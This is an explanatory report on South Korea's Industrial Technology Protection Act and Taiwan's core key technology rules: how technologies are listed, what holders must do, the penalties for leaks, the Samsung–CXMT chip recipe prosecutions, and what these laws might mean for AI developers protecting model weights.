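# South Korean and Taiwanese laws protecting core technologies, and what they suggest for AI developers

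## What core technology laws add to ordinary trade secret law

Under a core technology law, a government lists the technologies it regards as vital to the nation and punishes people who leak them abroad more heavily than ordinary thieves of business secrets. South Korea passed one in 2006, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology (Industrial Technology Protection Act for short), and Taiwan followed in 2022 by amending its National Security Act. Listed items are called national core technologies in South Korea and national core key technologies in Taiwan. Both laws add to trade secret law, which both places already had and which covers every industry.

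### An engineer leaves with the files

Suppose an engineer at a chip company copies the settings for a manufacturing process onto a private drive, resigns, and joins a competitor. Trade secret law can help the company only if the settings are not public, they have economic value because they are secret, and the company took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Taiwan applies this test under its *Trade Secrets Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2020), and South Korea applies much the same test under its *Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act* (Korean Law Information Center, 2020). Mondaq's *The Reverse Engineering Defense in Trade Secret Litigation* likens Taiwan's version to Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property.

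Careless companies tend to fail the requirement of reasonable measures. If every contractor could open the server that held the process settings, and nobody had signed a confidentiality agreement, a court may well find that there was no secret. Some copying is lawful even when a company has taken reasonable measures. A competitor can try to work out a process by taking a product apart, which lawyers call reverse engineering. In the Taiwanese case that Mondaq describes, though, the court thought it crucial whether the defendant had obtained the disputed drawing lawfully.

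If the files hold trade secrets, the company can sue in civil court. In Taiwan, it can ask the court to stop the engineer from using the files and to have the resulting products destroyed. It can also claim damages based on its lost profits or the other side's gains, and for deliberate misappropriation a court may award up to three times the proven loss. South Korea's National Assembly has raised that country's cap from three times to five, according to Asia Business Daily's *Punitive Damages Limit Raised from 3x to 5x*. Carelessness can be enough for civil liability. The new employer can also be liable if it knew where the files came from or was grossly negligent in failing to find out.

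Misusing a trade secret can also lead to prison, but a prosecutor must prove more than a claimant in a civil case. For the basic offence in Taiwan, the prosecutor must show that the accused acted for illicit gain or to harm the secret's holder. The prosecutor also needs a complaint from the victim, so a company can keep a leak quiet by not filing one. If the accused intended the secret for use in a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, no complaint is needed and the maximum sentence rises from five years to ten. South Korea also punishes use abroad more heavily, with a maximum of 15 years compared with 10 for domestic use.

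Ordinary trade secret law already treats a leak abroad as a worse offence than a domestic one, but it does not rank one secret above another. A recipe for instant noodles and the process for making an advanced memory chip get the same protection, and each owner decides how well to guard the secret and whether to sell it.

### The list, the duties, the approvals and the penalties

Core technology laws rank some technologies above others by designating them, which means formally listing them. Designation brings extra duties for companies that hold the technology and heavier penalties for people who leak it. In South Korea, the trade minister designates technologies after a committee deliberates. In Taiwan, the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science policy body, selects them and the cabinet announces them. An engineer who is thinking of leaving can read the public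 list beforehand, whereas a court rules on whether something was a trade secret only after somebody has taken it.

An engineer can learn more from some entries on Taiwan's list of core technologies than from others. Lee and Li's *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies*, a newsletter from a Taiwanese law firm, reproduces the 22 entries of the first list, from December 2023. One covers manufacturing technology for chips with "processes of 14nm and below". The industry labels successive generations of chips in nanometres (nm), so any chip engineer can apply this threshold to their own work. Another entry reads, in full, "Chip security technology". The government later added 10 technologies, as Chuang and Hsiao reported in *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*.

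Korean companies that hold a listed technology must also guard it. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as it stood in January 2023, requires them to set up protected zones and control who enters them, manage the turnover of specialist staff, and sign confidentiality agreements. They must also report any leak, or likely leak, immediately to the ministry and an intelligence agency. Trade secret law makes precautions a condition of protection, so an owner who skips them loses the case. Designation makes precautions compulsory, and the duty to report means a company cannot choose to keep a leak quiet.

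Core technology laws differ most from trade secret law in restricting what owners may do with their own technology. Ordinary trade secret law lets owners license a secret to a foreign company, or sell it outright, without anyone's permission. A Korean company needs the minister's approval to transfer a national core technology abroad if government research money helped to develop it. Otherwise, the company must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can still block it on national security grounds. Similar rules apply to foreign takeovers of companies that hold these technologies. "Transfer" has a broad meaning. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim says exports include posting staff to a foreign company long-term, filing technical documents in a foreign court, and letting a foreign company view files in cloud storage.

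Then there is punishment. The table compares the prison terms and fines for an individual under each kind of law.

| | Ordinary trade secret, used at home | Ordinary trade secret, for use abroad | Listed technology, leaked abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 10 years, or a fine of up to 500 million won | Up to 15 years, or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won | At least 3 years, with a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (1.5 billion before July 2025) |
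| Taiwan | Up to 5 years, with a possible fine of NT$1 million to NT$10 million | 1 to 10 years, with a possible fine of NT$3 million to NT$50 million | 5 to 12 years, with a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, for acting on behalf of a foreign party |

TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022) gives the Taiwanese figures for listed technology, and Financial News reported the higher Korean fine. For ordinary trade secrets, courts in both places can exceed the stated fines when the offender gained a lot.

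On paper, core technology laws mainly limit how lenient a judge can be, because they raise minimum sentences more than maximum ones. In Taiwan, the minimum sentence for a leak abroad rises from one year to five, while the maximum rises from 10 years to 12. In South Korea, the trade secret statute sets no specific minimum for a leak abroad, while the Industrial Technology Protection Act sets a minimum of three years.

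South Korea has all four of these features, while Taiwan's statute covers much less. The official Chinese text, *國家安全法* in the government database 全國法規資料庫, has one article on core key technology, which prohibits certain acts and sets the rules for listing. The article does not impose security duties on companies or set up a system for approving transfers. Some controls exist outside that article. For instance, Lee and Li mention that staff working on core key technologies need approval before they travel to mainland China if the economics ministry funds more than half of their project.

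The two laws also protect slightly different things. In Taiwan, a prosecutor has to show that the stolen information was a trade secret and that it belonged to a listed technology. Liu Yi-chun, a Taiwanese prosecutor quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), objected that this double test makes convictions much harder to win, and wanted Taiwan to copy South Korea. She has a point, since the Korean definition of protected technology rests on official designation or certification and does not require the three elements of a trade secret. Korean prosecutors must still prove that the defendant took the technology by improper means, broke a duty of confidentiality, or knowingly dealt in what someone else had taken.

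### Why South Korea and Taiwan took this path

Both economies depend heavily on chips, and on a few companies that make them. South Korea exported $62.98 billion of semiconductors in November 2026, 51.8 percent of its total exports that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix lead the world market in memory chips, as 박 (2026) notes in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. They are also the largest companies on the Korean stock exchange. In June 2026 SK hynix overtook Samsung, which had been the exchange's most valuable company for 25 years, Jun (2026) reported in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*.

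Integrated circuits made up $31.17 billion of Taiwan's $96.76 billion in exports in October, a little under a third. Electronic components, which include integrated circuits, and information and audiovisual products together made up 83 percent, based on figures in 何 (2026), *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*. Taiwan's central company is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for the American designer Nvidia.

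These figures come from a boom. Growth rates published with the Korean trade ministry's November total imply that chips were only about 28 percent of exports a year earlier, and part of the jump reflects higher memory prices. South Korea's law is also twenty years old, so the present boom cannot explain why it exists. Still, 28 percent is a lot for one industry, and it gives a government more reason to care about leaks than the owner of the secret has. A company that loses a process to a foreign competitor counts its own lost sales, but has no particular reason to count the harm to suppliers, jobs and tax revenue. It may even profit from selling the process abroad itself. That is the best argument for binding owners as well as thieves. To limit the drawbacks of designation, the Korean statute requires ministers to keep it to the "minimum extent necessary" and to weigh the spread of technology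 when choosing what to designate.

The other reason is recruitment by Chinese competitors. In *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties* (2023), Po-Chien Chen, a partner at the law firm Jones Day, linked Taiwan's 2022 amendment directly to the growing number of Taiwanese engineers whom these competitors were attracting. When the first list came out, the Taipei Times article *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security* tied the poaching to Beijing's drive to make its own chips. A civil judgment is a weak remedy in these cases because a court in Taipei can order a local competitor to stop using stolen files but has little power over a factory in China.

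In South Korea, too, China was involved in most of the overseas technology leak cases that police referred to prosecutors in 2024 (20 of 27), according to Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. Police referred 9 such cases in 2021. Stricter policing may explain some of the rise, because the National Police Agency ran a special crackdown on leaks in 2022. South Korea's intelligence service counted 552 leaks to foreign countries between 2003 and 2023, according to *Changing South Korea's Espionage Law is Good for Business* by Ben Forney, a doctoral researcher at Seoul National University.

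Forney adds that in over half of industrial espionage cases, foreign firms used generous offers to recruit veteran specialists who had worked for the victim. That share can only apply to leaks abroad because, according to police figures he also cites, 517 of 589 thefts of technology and trade secrets over five years were between domestic parties. The core technology law's heaviest penalties therefore address a small share of cases and have to be justified by how much damage a single leak abroad can do.

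### What an AI developer has to protect

Companies that build advanced AI models also live off information that is worth much less once a competitor has it. Their secrets fall roughly into four kinds:

- Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model.
- Training code and data are the programs that produce the weights and the text, images and other material those programs work through.
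- Research insights are findings about which methods work and which fail, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.
- Staff knowledge is the skill and experience that researchers take with them when they change employer.

Model weights and code are files, so what the engineer did with the private drive could also happen at an AI company. A developer that guards these files properly should be able to meet all three elements of a trade secret. Insights and staff knowledge are harder to protect, because people cannot return or delete what they remember. Chip makers have the same problem, which helps to explain why the Korean duties cover staff turnover as well as physical access and documents.

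South Korea has had a core technology law for twenty years and Taiwan for about four. Their record in chips may give AI developers and their governments a model to follow. That depends partly on whether the threat of long prison sentences has kept engineers from taking files when they leave, and partly on whether rules designed with factories in mind suit a company whose most valuable asset is its model weights.

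## How South Korea designates and controls national core technologies, 2006 to 2023

The Industrial Technology Protection Act was milder in 2006 than it is today. It controlled exports of listed technology but did not restrict foreign takeovers or set a minimum sentence for leaks abroad. South Korea's National Assembly added takeover rules in 2011 and a three-year minimum sentence for leaks abroad in 2019. In January 2023, the Assembly made some offences easier to prove. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2023) lists 13 amending acts, including the January 2023 one.

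The act's broadest category, "industrial technology", covers anything a ministry has designated or certified under this act or several others, including new construction methods, health technologies and techniques for casting and welding. National core technologies are the industrial technologies that could seriously harm national security or the economy if leaked abroad. Stealing any industrial technology is a crime under the act, but the export and takeover rules apply only to national core technologies.

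### How a technology gets onto the list

The trade minister can propose a technology, and so can the head of any other ministry that is responsible for the field. If the trade minister picks something from another ministry's field, the two have to consult first. Article 9 tells ministers to weigh four things when they choose:

- how far the technology affects national security and the economy
- the market share of the products that use it, in Korea and abroad
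- where research in the field is heading
- the benefits of letting technology spread

The article attaches no numbers to any of these, so a large market share does not put a technology on the list automatically.

A specialist committee for the field then reviews the proposal before it goes to the Industrial Technology Protection Committee, which has up to 25 members, including vice-ministers, a nominee of an intelligence agency and outside experts. A company that holds the technology can ask for a hearing, which the committee must grant, but the company gets no vote. After the committee deliberates, the trade minister may designate the technology and must then announce the decision publicly.

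The trade minister also chairs the committee, so one official can propose a technology, lead the debate about it and make the final decision. This makes the committee a weak check on a ministry that wants to list too many technologies.

Changes and cancellations go through the same process. Article 9 sets no expiry date, so an entry stays on the list until a minister removes it. In July 2024 the ministry removed three nuclear power technologies because they had become generally known, according to an article on asialaw by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko. The Asia Business Daily's *The 49th Industrial Technology Protection Committee Meeting Held* reported that the committee approved these changes on 29 February 2024, more than four months before they took effect.

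A company can check whether the list covers its technology by reading the public notice, and if the wording is unclear, it can ask the minister for a ruling. The National Assembly added the ruling procedure in 2011 and a similar one for other industrial technology in 2015. Under the 2023 text, asking was voluntary, but a company that did not ask risked breaking the export rules. Since July 2025, the ministry has been able to tell some holders of technology to apply for a ruling, according to a Shin & Kim newsletter on the amended decree.

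### What the entries look like

The list has grown slowly. It had 71 technologies in 12 fields after a revision in January 2021, as Moon reported in *Addition of National Core Technologies Including Samsung and SK Ultra-Small Image Sensors*. By early 2024 it had 75 in 13 fields, among them semiconductors, displays, cars and railways, steel, shipbuilding, nuclear power, aerospace and robotics. The July 2024 revision added four technologies and removed three, bringing the total to 76. Three more followed in May 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Management of 513 Strategic Technologies* gave the total as 79 in March 2026.

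Many entries set a technical threshold. The January 2021 revision added image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, but only those of one micrometre or less. Another entry covers NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones and laptops when the power is off. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking memory cells in layers. Until July 2024, the entry covered design, process and device technology for any multi-layer 3D NAND flash, or for flash of 30 nanometres or less. The revised entry covers flash with 64 or more layers.

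asialaw's article presents this as one of 24 renamings, which the ministry made because companies kept complaining that the wording was unclear. It did more than clarify, though. On the English wording, a process for 48-layer flash was a national core technology on 4 July 2024 and had ceased to be one by the next day. Steel had a similar change, where the threshold for reinforcing bars went from a yield strength of 600 megapascals to 700. Other entries grew. The one for high-nickel battery cathodes now includes the precursor, the material from which manufacturers make the cathode.

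The most interesting change was to the entry for cameras, radar and other core parts of self-driving cars. It now covers only technology that has been on the market for less than three years, so parts drop out as they age without the committee having to act. None of the other 23 reworded entries has a time limit like this.

An engineer can tell from the thresholds which products the list covers, but can learn little about which documents it covers. The flash entry covers "design, process, and device technologies", which could mean the complete recipe for a chip or a single setting on one machine. Someone who takes one spreadsheet may reasonably be unsure whether it counts, and the prison term depends on whether it does.

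### What holders must do

Once a technology is listed, the security duties described earlier apply: protected zones, control of staff turnover, confidentiality agreements and immediate reports of leaks. The act also allows holders to inspect people's belongings at the entrance, and nobody may refuse such measures without a good reason. Since the 2019 amendment, public bodies may release information about a national core technology only if the release is unlikely to harm national security or the economy, the minister consents and the committee has considered the release.

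The penalties for holders who neglected these duties were small in 2023. A company that failed to report a leak faced an administrative fine of up to 10 million won, or about $7,700 at the 2023 exchange rate used by CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the act. The same maximum applied to anyone who obstructed security measures or withheld data from a ministry survey. The act set no fine for a company that never set up protected zones. The minister could recommend improvements, and the company then had to draw up a plan and report the results to the minister.

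A large chip maker has its own reasons to guard its processes, so the lack of a fine for failing to do so may not matter much in practice. The small fine for not reporting a leak is more of a problem, because a company that fears for its share price or reputation could decide to keep quiet and pay the 10 million won. The government can still hear of a leak from others, since the act lets it reward people who report that technology has leaked abroad and requires it to protect them if they ask.

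### Exports and takeovers

Exports of technology developed with government research money need the minister's approval, while other exports need only a report. The minister can refuse approval on economic as well as security grounds, but can stop a reported export only if it is likely to have a material impact on national security. In both cases the minister must first consult the relevant ministry and take the matter to the committee. A company unsure whether its planned export raises a security issue can ask for a review beforehand.

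The ministry's guidelines, which Shin & Kim summarise, also treat technical guidance, joint research with a foreign company, and material that a company submits for certification overseas as exports. A lecture can count too, if the audience is a specific institution and the talk in effect hands over the technology. Academic researchers might find this the hardest rule to follow, because explaining methods to other institutions is a normal part of their work.

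Under the 2006 act, a foreign company could avoid export controls by buying the Korean company that held the technology. According to Park and Lee, amendments in force from January 2012 restricted such deals for the first time. A further change in February 2020 brought in the present system, according to Lee & Ko. It works much like the export rules, and whether a deal needs approval or only a report again depends on who paid for the research. The minister may attach conditions to an approval.

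Shin & Kim also explain when a foreign investment is large enough to count. A purchase of 50 percent or more of the shares counts, including shares that relatives or controlled companies buy alongside the investor. A smaller stake counts if it makes the investor the largest shareholder, with dominant influence over management or the appointment of executives. A loan counts if it lets the lender dominate the choice of most executives. An ordinary foreign fund that owns a few percent of a chip maker meets none of these conditions.

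If the Korean company discovers that a foreign investor is trying to take it over, it has to tell the minister without delay, even when it does not want the deal. The minister can then ask the investor to cooperate with the review, and can stop or reverse a deal that threatens national security.

### Offences and penalties in 2023

Article 14 lists the prohibited acts. Three cover the typical leak: taking industrial technology by improper means, disclosing it in breach of confidentiality, and knowingly dealing in technology that someone else took or disclosed in these ways. The duty of confidentiality binds students and professors as well as employees. Other provisions cover former insiders who keep copies after the owner asks for them back, companies that export without approval, and parties to an unauthorised takeover.

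The penalties depended on the technology and on where the offender meant it to end up:

- **Core technology, for use abroad:** at least three years in prison, plus a fine of up to 1.5 billion won, for the three typical kinds of leak.
- **Other offences with use abroad in mind:** up to 15 years, or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won. This includes leaks of industrial technology that is not on the core list.
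- **No foreign use intended:** up to 10 years, or a fine of up to one billion won, for most of the same acts.
- **Gross negligence:** up to three years, or a fine of up to 300 million won, for somebody who should have realised that the technology was stolen.

Attempts were also punishable. People who only planned to leak technology abroad faced up to three years in prison, and courts had to confiscate an offender's gains.

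The three-year minimum did not apply to owners of the technology. A company that exported its own core technology without approval committed a crime, but its managers faced the second level of penalty, which has no minimum. If the export only needed a report, failing to file one was not an offence under Article 14. The minister could order the company to stop and undo the export, and only defying that order was a crime. The rules for takeovers were stricter, because knowingly going ahead without a required report was an offence.

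An offender sentenced to the three-year minimum could still avoid prison, because South Korea's Criminal Act allows judges to suspend prison terms of up to three years. The offender then serves the term only if he or she breaks set conditions.

Until April 2023, an employee who disclosed industrial technology in breach of confidentiality was guilty only if prosecutors could prove that he or she did so to make an unjust profit or harm the employer. An amendment made that January replaced this test of purpose with one of knowledge, so it became enough that the employee knew the harm would follow. The same change applied to unauthorised takeovers, where the parties now only had to know that the technology would be used abroad. *韓国知的財産ニュース 2023 年 1 月前期* (2023), a newsletter from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, contains a Japanese translation of the amendment.

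A person can know that an act will cause harm without intending that harm. Suppose an engineer takes process files to a new job because they will save her weeks of work. She does not want to hurt her old employer, but she knows that a competitor's use of the files will. Under the old wording, her lawyer could argue that harm was not her purpose. That argument would help her much less under the new wording. Shin & Kim predicted more disputes over employees who change jobs, because a court could infer the harm from the leak itself.

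Shin & Kim went further and overstated the change, writing that a person could now be punished for a prohibited act merely for knowing that the technology was industrial technology. The amendment changed three items in Article 14 but not the penalty article, under which both of the heavier penalties still required an intention that the technology be used in a foreign country. As the firm notes, the Supreme Court had already ruled that courts may not presume this intention just because someone knowingly leaked industrial technology. They have to consider the person's job, motives and methods, and the relationship between the company that owned the technology and the one that received it.

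So the 2023 amendment made it easier to convict an insider, but no easier to apply the three-year minimum. If the engineer's new employer is a chip maker in China, it may be obvious that she meant the files to go abroad. But if prosecutors find the files on a drive at her home before she has accepted any job, they may be able to prove an offence without proving that intent.

### Three overlapping statutes

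A chip process can fall under up to three Korean laws at once. The newest, the Strategic Industries Act, took effect in August 2022 and created a separate list of national advanced strategic technologies.

| Law | What it protects | Who decides what is covered | Penalty for a leak abroad in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Any trade secret | No list; a court decides after the event | Up to 15 years, or a fine of up to 1.5 billion won |
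| Industrial Technology Protection Act | National core technologies and other industrial technology | The trade minister, after the Industrial Technology Protection Committee deliberates (core technologies) | Core technologies: at least 3 years, with a fine of up to 1.5 billion won |
| Strategic Industries Act | National advanced strategic technologies | The trade minister, after a separate committee deliberates | At least 5 years, with a fine of up to 2 billion won |

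The newest law, the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness ...* (2022), imposes restrictions but also lets companies on its list get tax incentives and other support. Holders of national core technologies get no direct support, so companies have little reason to volunteer for the national core technology list.

The strategic list is much shorter. It began in June 2023 with 17 technologies: eight for semiconductors, four for displays, three for rechargeable batteries and two for biotechnology. Two more, in robotics and defence, were added in 2025. The two lists overlap, but each includes technologies that the other doesn't. Holders of strategic technologies need approval for every export and foreign takeover, regardless of who paid for the research, and face extra rules on specialist staff.

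The Unfair Competition Prevention Act still applies to trade secrets that no ministry has listed. It also keeps the older mental element, which requires prosecutors to show a purpose of making illegal profit or harming the secret's holder, as 조용순 (2023) explains in *영업비밀 침해죄에서의 영리가해 목적에 대한 고찰*. After April 2023, an insider who leaked a listed process was therefore easier to convict than one who leaked an ordinary trade secret, and also faced a longer sentence.

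### Sharing a process with a plant in China

Suppose a Korean memory-chip maker owns a factory in China through a local subsidiary. Its engineers in Korea have developed a process for making flash memory with more than 200 layers, and the company wants the Chinese factory to use it.

The process is well above the 64-layer threshold, so it is a national core technology, as it would have been under the older wording. Article 11 covers transfers to any foreign corporation and makes no exception for subsidiaries, so it applies even when the company moves the process between its own factories. If the subsidiary later builds a second factory in China, passing the process on to it counts as a new export under the ministry's guidelines, and the first approval does not cover it.

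Next the company has to establish who paid for the research. This may be difficult, since a modern chip process builds on many years of projects and Article 11 sets no minimum share of public money. If government funds contributed, the company applies for approval; otherwise it files a report. It must also check the strategic list, because it needs approval for any process listed there, whoever funded the research. An approval under the Strategic Industries Act also satisfies the Industrial Technology Protection Act, so the company need not apply twice.

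If the committee allows the transfer, more people in China will learn the process, and some may later work for Chinese competitors. If it refuses, the factory will keep making older chips and gradually lose value, which hurts only a Korean company. Neither outcome is clearly better for the Korean economy, and the act does not tell the committee how to weigh them. Even if the committee approves the transfer, US export controls on semiconductor technology may still block it.

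While it waits, the company has to be careful about everyday contact between the two sites. If an engineer in Korea talks a colleague in China through a fault in the new process, that may be technical guidance, which counts as an export. Giving the Chinese staff access to a shared folder may also count as an export.

If the company needed approval and went ahead without it, the managers responsible could face up to 15 years in prison. The company could be fined as well, unless it had supervised them properly. The minister could also order the company to reverse what it had done, but even if the factory deleted the files and returned the equipment, its engineers would still know how the process works.

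## South Korean prosecutions over chip technology leaked to China

South Korean courts have sent several engineers to prison for taking chip technology to China, but charges under the Industrial Technology Protection Act have often been hard to prove. In some cases prosecutors proved that the defendants had misused trade secrets but could not show that the technology was on an official list. The main exception involves a process for making memory chips that was leaked from Samsung Electronics in 2016 to a Chinese start-up, which is now the world's fourth-largest maker of memory chips.

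### The 18-nanometre recipe

The process makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing it and in 2016 became the first company to make DRAM at 18 nanometres, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The start-up, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was founded the same year and is based in Hefei, China.

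To copy such a process, a competitor needs the process recipe plan, which lists roughly 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the equipment and settings for each. Taking apart a finished chip reveals its structure but not most of those settings.

Prosecutors allege that CXMT meant to obtain Samsung's recipe from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, which is based on a Korean news report about leaked court documents, describes a plan called Project Hefei. The plan supposedly set dates for obtaining the recipe (September 2016), hiring key Samsung engineers (October 2016), finishing development (July 2017) and producing 10,000 wafers a month (August 2018). This account comes from the prosecution, although the headline credits it to a court. One defendant, a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon, has confirmed that he helped present an investment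 plan of that name to CXMT's executives in August 2016, but he has not confirmed the timetable for obtaining the recipe.

Jeon told the court that CXMT's own first recipe was poor. It had 536 steps, and a later version had 615. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports the prosecution's claim that the number jumped after CXMT hired an unnamed specialist in ion implantation, a step that fires charged atoms into the silicon. 채 credits another recruit, Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process. Investigators concluded that Park copied the process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before he resigned. After he arrived, CXMT quickly completed the 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps again.

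Jeon gave another reason to think the recipe was Samsung's. In 2018 CXMT spent about 1.5 trillion won on equipment for a production line and ordered all of it at once. Jeon testified that no company would risk this without a recipe that was sure to work, and that he was "100 percent" certain it was Samsung's. His job was planning such purchases, so he knew the investment side well. But he was also hoping for a shorter sentence, and he told the same appeal court that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology.

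CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023. Prosecutors estimate that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. In *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology*, Son, Lee and Kim (2026) cite figures from the research firm Omdia that show CXMT's share of the DRAM market rising from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in early 2026. They blame the leak for much of this rise, but they also mention that CXMT acquired patents originally from the German company Qimonda and hired staff from Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory industry. Nobody has shown how much of CXMT's growth came from the leak.

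### How investigators found the leak

The theft went undetected for about six years. Park may have copied by hand because doing so leaves no download record. In 2022, investigators looking into the theft of designs for chip-making equipment searched a server and found a presentation file named "material photos" in Korean. According to Chae, it contained photographs of Samsung's recipe.

The investigation led to Kim, a former Samsung manager who was CXMT's first head of development and a suspect in the equipment case. After Kim's arrest, Park complained to Jeon from China that Kim had taken photographs despite being told not to. Park then disappeared. He is still in China, and Interpol has circulated a red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest him.

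The man who allegedly took the recipe from Samsung has never stood trial. The defendants in Seoul worked with the recipe at CXMT or took part in the equipment theft.

### The sentences so far

| Defendant | Role | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, former Samsung manager | CXMT's first head of development | 6 years and a fine of 200 million won on appeal (July 2025); sent back for retrial in January 2026 |
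| Bang, formerly of the equipment maker Eugene Technology | Accomplice in the equipment theft | 2 years 6 months on appeal; also sent back |
| Jeon, former Samsung employee | Planned equipment purchases at CXMT | 5 years on appeal (October 2026) |
| Yang and two colleagues | CXMT's second development team | On trial |
| Park, former Samsung engineer | Allegedly copied the recipe | Fugitive in China |

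Prosecutors charged Kim in 2024 with the equipment theft and with leaking the 18-nanometre process and using it at CXMT. They also accused him of luring many engineers away from Samsung and its affiliates with high salaries. In February 2025, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won (about $138,000). DIGITIMES also reported the sentence in *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*.

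The Seoul High Court cut Kim's sentence by a year in July 2025. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) says the judges did not believe Kim's claim that he had neither ordered nor agreed to the use of the technology. But they counted in his favor that he had cooperated with prosecutors and had no part in leaking Samsung's "core business", which presumably means that someone else took the recipe. Korean Law Demystified's *Trade Secret Crimes* (2026), a legal blog post, instead cites Kim's poor chances of finding work in South Korea and his family's need for an income.

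Prosecutors charged Jeon in May 2025 with acting together with Kim (Lee, 2026, *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*). Jeon had joined Samsung from a technical high school in 1987 and worked there for 28 years. He denied everything throughout his first trial. In April 2026 the court found that the leaked data was national core technology and that Jeon had joined the conspiracy (Reuters, 2026, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*). It concluded that he had used Samsung's technology knowing it had been leaked, and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

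The judges doubted whether large companies had paid their staff enough for keeping trade secrets, and they counted this in his favour.

Jeon confessed on appeal and apologised to Samsung in court. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence to five years. The court accepted that he had gathered information on equipment spending but had not worked on the process, and noted that he was giving evidence in another CXMT trial. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

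That other trial concerns some of the remaining defendants. Reuters reports that prosecutors indicted ten people in 2025, including Jeon. Yang, CXMT's second head of development, and two members of his team have faced charges since October 2025. Prosecutors say each of the three earned 1.5 billion to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung had paid them. In August 2026 a founding employee of CXMT testified that its chief executive and chief technology officer had tried to obtain Samsung's recipe, according to *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지* (권, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that testimony.

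### Handing a secret to an accomplice

In January 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the ruling against Kim and two accomplices. The dispute concerned what they had done with the equipment designs, so the judgment has little to do with the DRAM recipe.

Eugene Technology makes deposition equipment, which coats wafers with very thin layers of material. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China*, the group took Eugene Technology's design and assembly drawings in 2022 and put them on a private server in South Korea. The group used the drawings to make equipment, and knew that companies abroad, including a chip company in Shanghai, would use the drawings. Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026) adds that members of the group allegedly passed secrets to one another and explained the parts that some did not understand.

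The lower courts convicted the defendants of using trade secrets and treated the upload as part of that use, but acquitted them of disclosing and acquiring the same secrets. The judges reasoned that if several people agree to use a drawing, sharing it within the group is just a step towards using it and creates no separate danger to the owner. The courts also acquitted the defendants of violating the Industrial Technology Protection Act by disclosing the drawings.

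On 15 January 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, The Asia Business Daily's *Use and Acquisition/Disclosure of Trade Secrets Constitute Separate Offenses* reports. On the same day the same judges decided a similar case, and the text of that judgment, 대법원 (2026), sets out the argument in full. Yoon & Yang's *Korean Supreme Court Recognizes Separate Offenses of "Disclosure" and "Acquisition"* (2026) lists the same grounds for the ruling on Kim:

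1. **The wording of the statute.** Article 18 of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act once punished only current and former staff who disclosed secrets. In 2004 the National Assembly added acquiring and using them, and in 2019 it added further acts, such as keeping a secret after the owner has asked for it back. Each is a separate crime in the text.
2. **The purpose of those changes.** The Assembly wanted to punish more kinds of conduct, so courts should not fold several crimes into one.
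3. **Use doesn't depend on a handover.** An engineer who knows a process from her own job can use it without acquiring it from anyone. When people do pass a secret on and then use it, the owner suffers more than from use alone.
4. **Fair sentencing.** Under the lower courts' approach, people who did more could face a lighter penalty.

Suppose two engineers agree to build a machine from a stolen drawing, and one emails the drawing to the other. The police arrest them after they have started work but before they have managed to use the drawing. If the email counts only as part of the planned use, they are guilty only of attempted use, and a judge may reduce their sentences because the attempt failed. Two engineers who exchange the same drawing with no plan to build anything have completed the crimes of disclosure and acquisition, and cannot get that reduction.

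The fourth ground is the most convincing, because a rule that rewards people for agreeing to go further is hard to defend. The lower courts did have a point, since the statute punishes disclosure to a "third party" and an accomplice can look like part of the same side. The Supreme Court answered that anyone who doesn't yet know the secret counts as a third party, whatever the two have agreed. That makes sense for trade secrets, since each new person who knows one can take it to another company.

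A group that shares files freely can now face many charges. *Supreme Court raises criminal stakes in Samsung chip tech leak* (Moon, 2026) describes the ruling as significantly widening the defendants' criminal exposure, but their sentences may rise by much less. Kim received six years when the maximum for an overseas trade secret offence was already 15, so the legal maximum did not limit his sentence.

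The Supreme Court also restored the charge under the Industrial Technology Protection Act. It held that uploading the drawings was a single act that broke both laws. In such cases South Korean judges convict under both and apply the heavier penalty.

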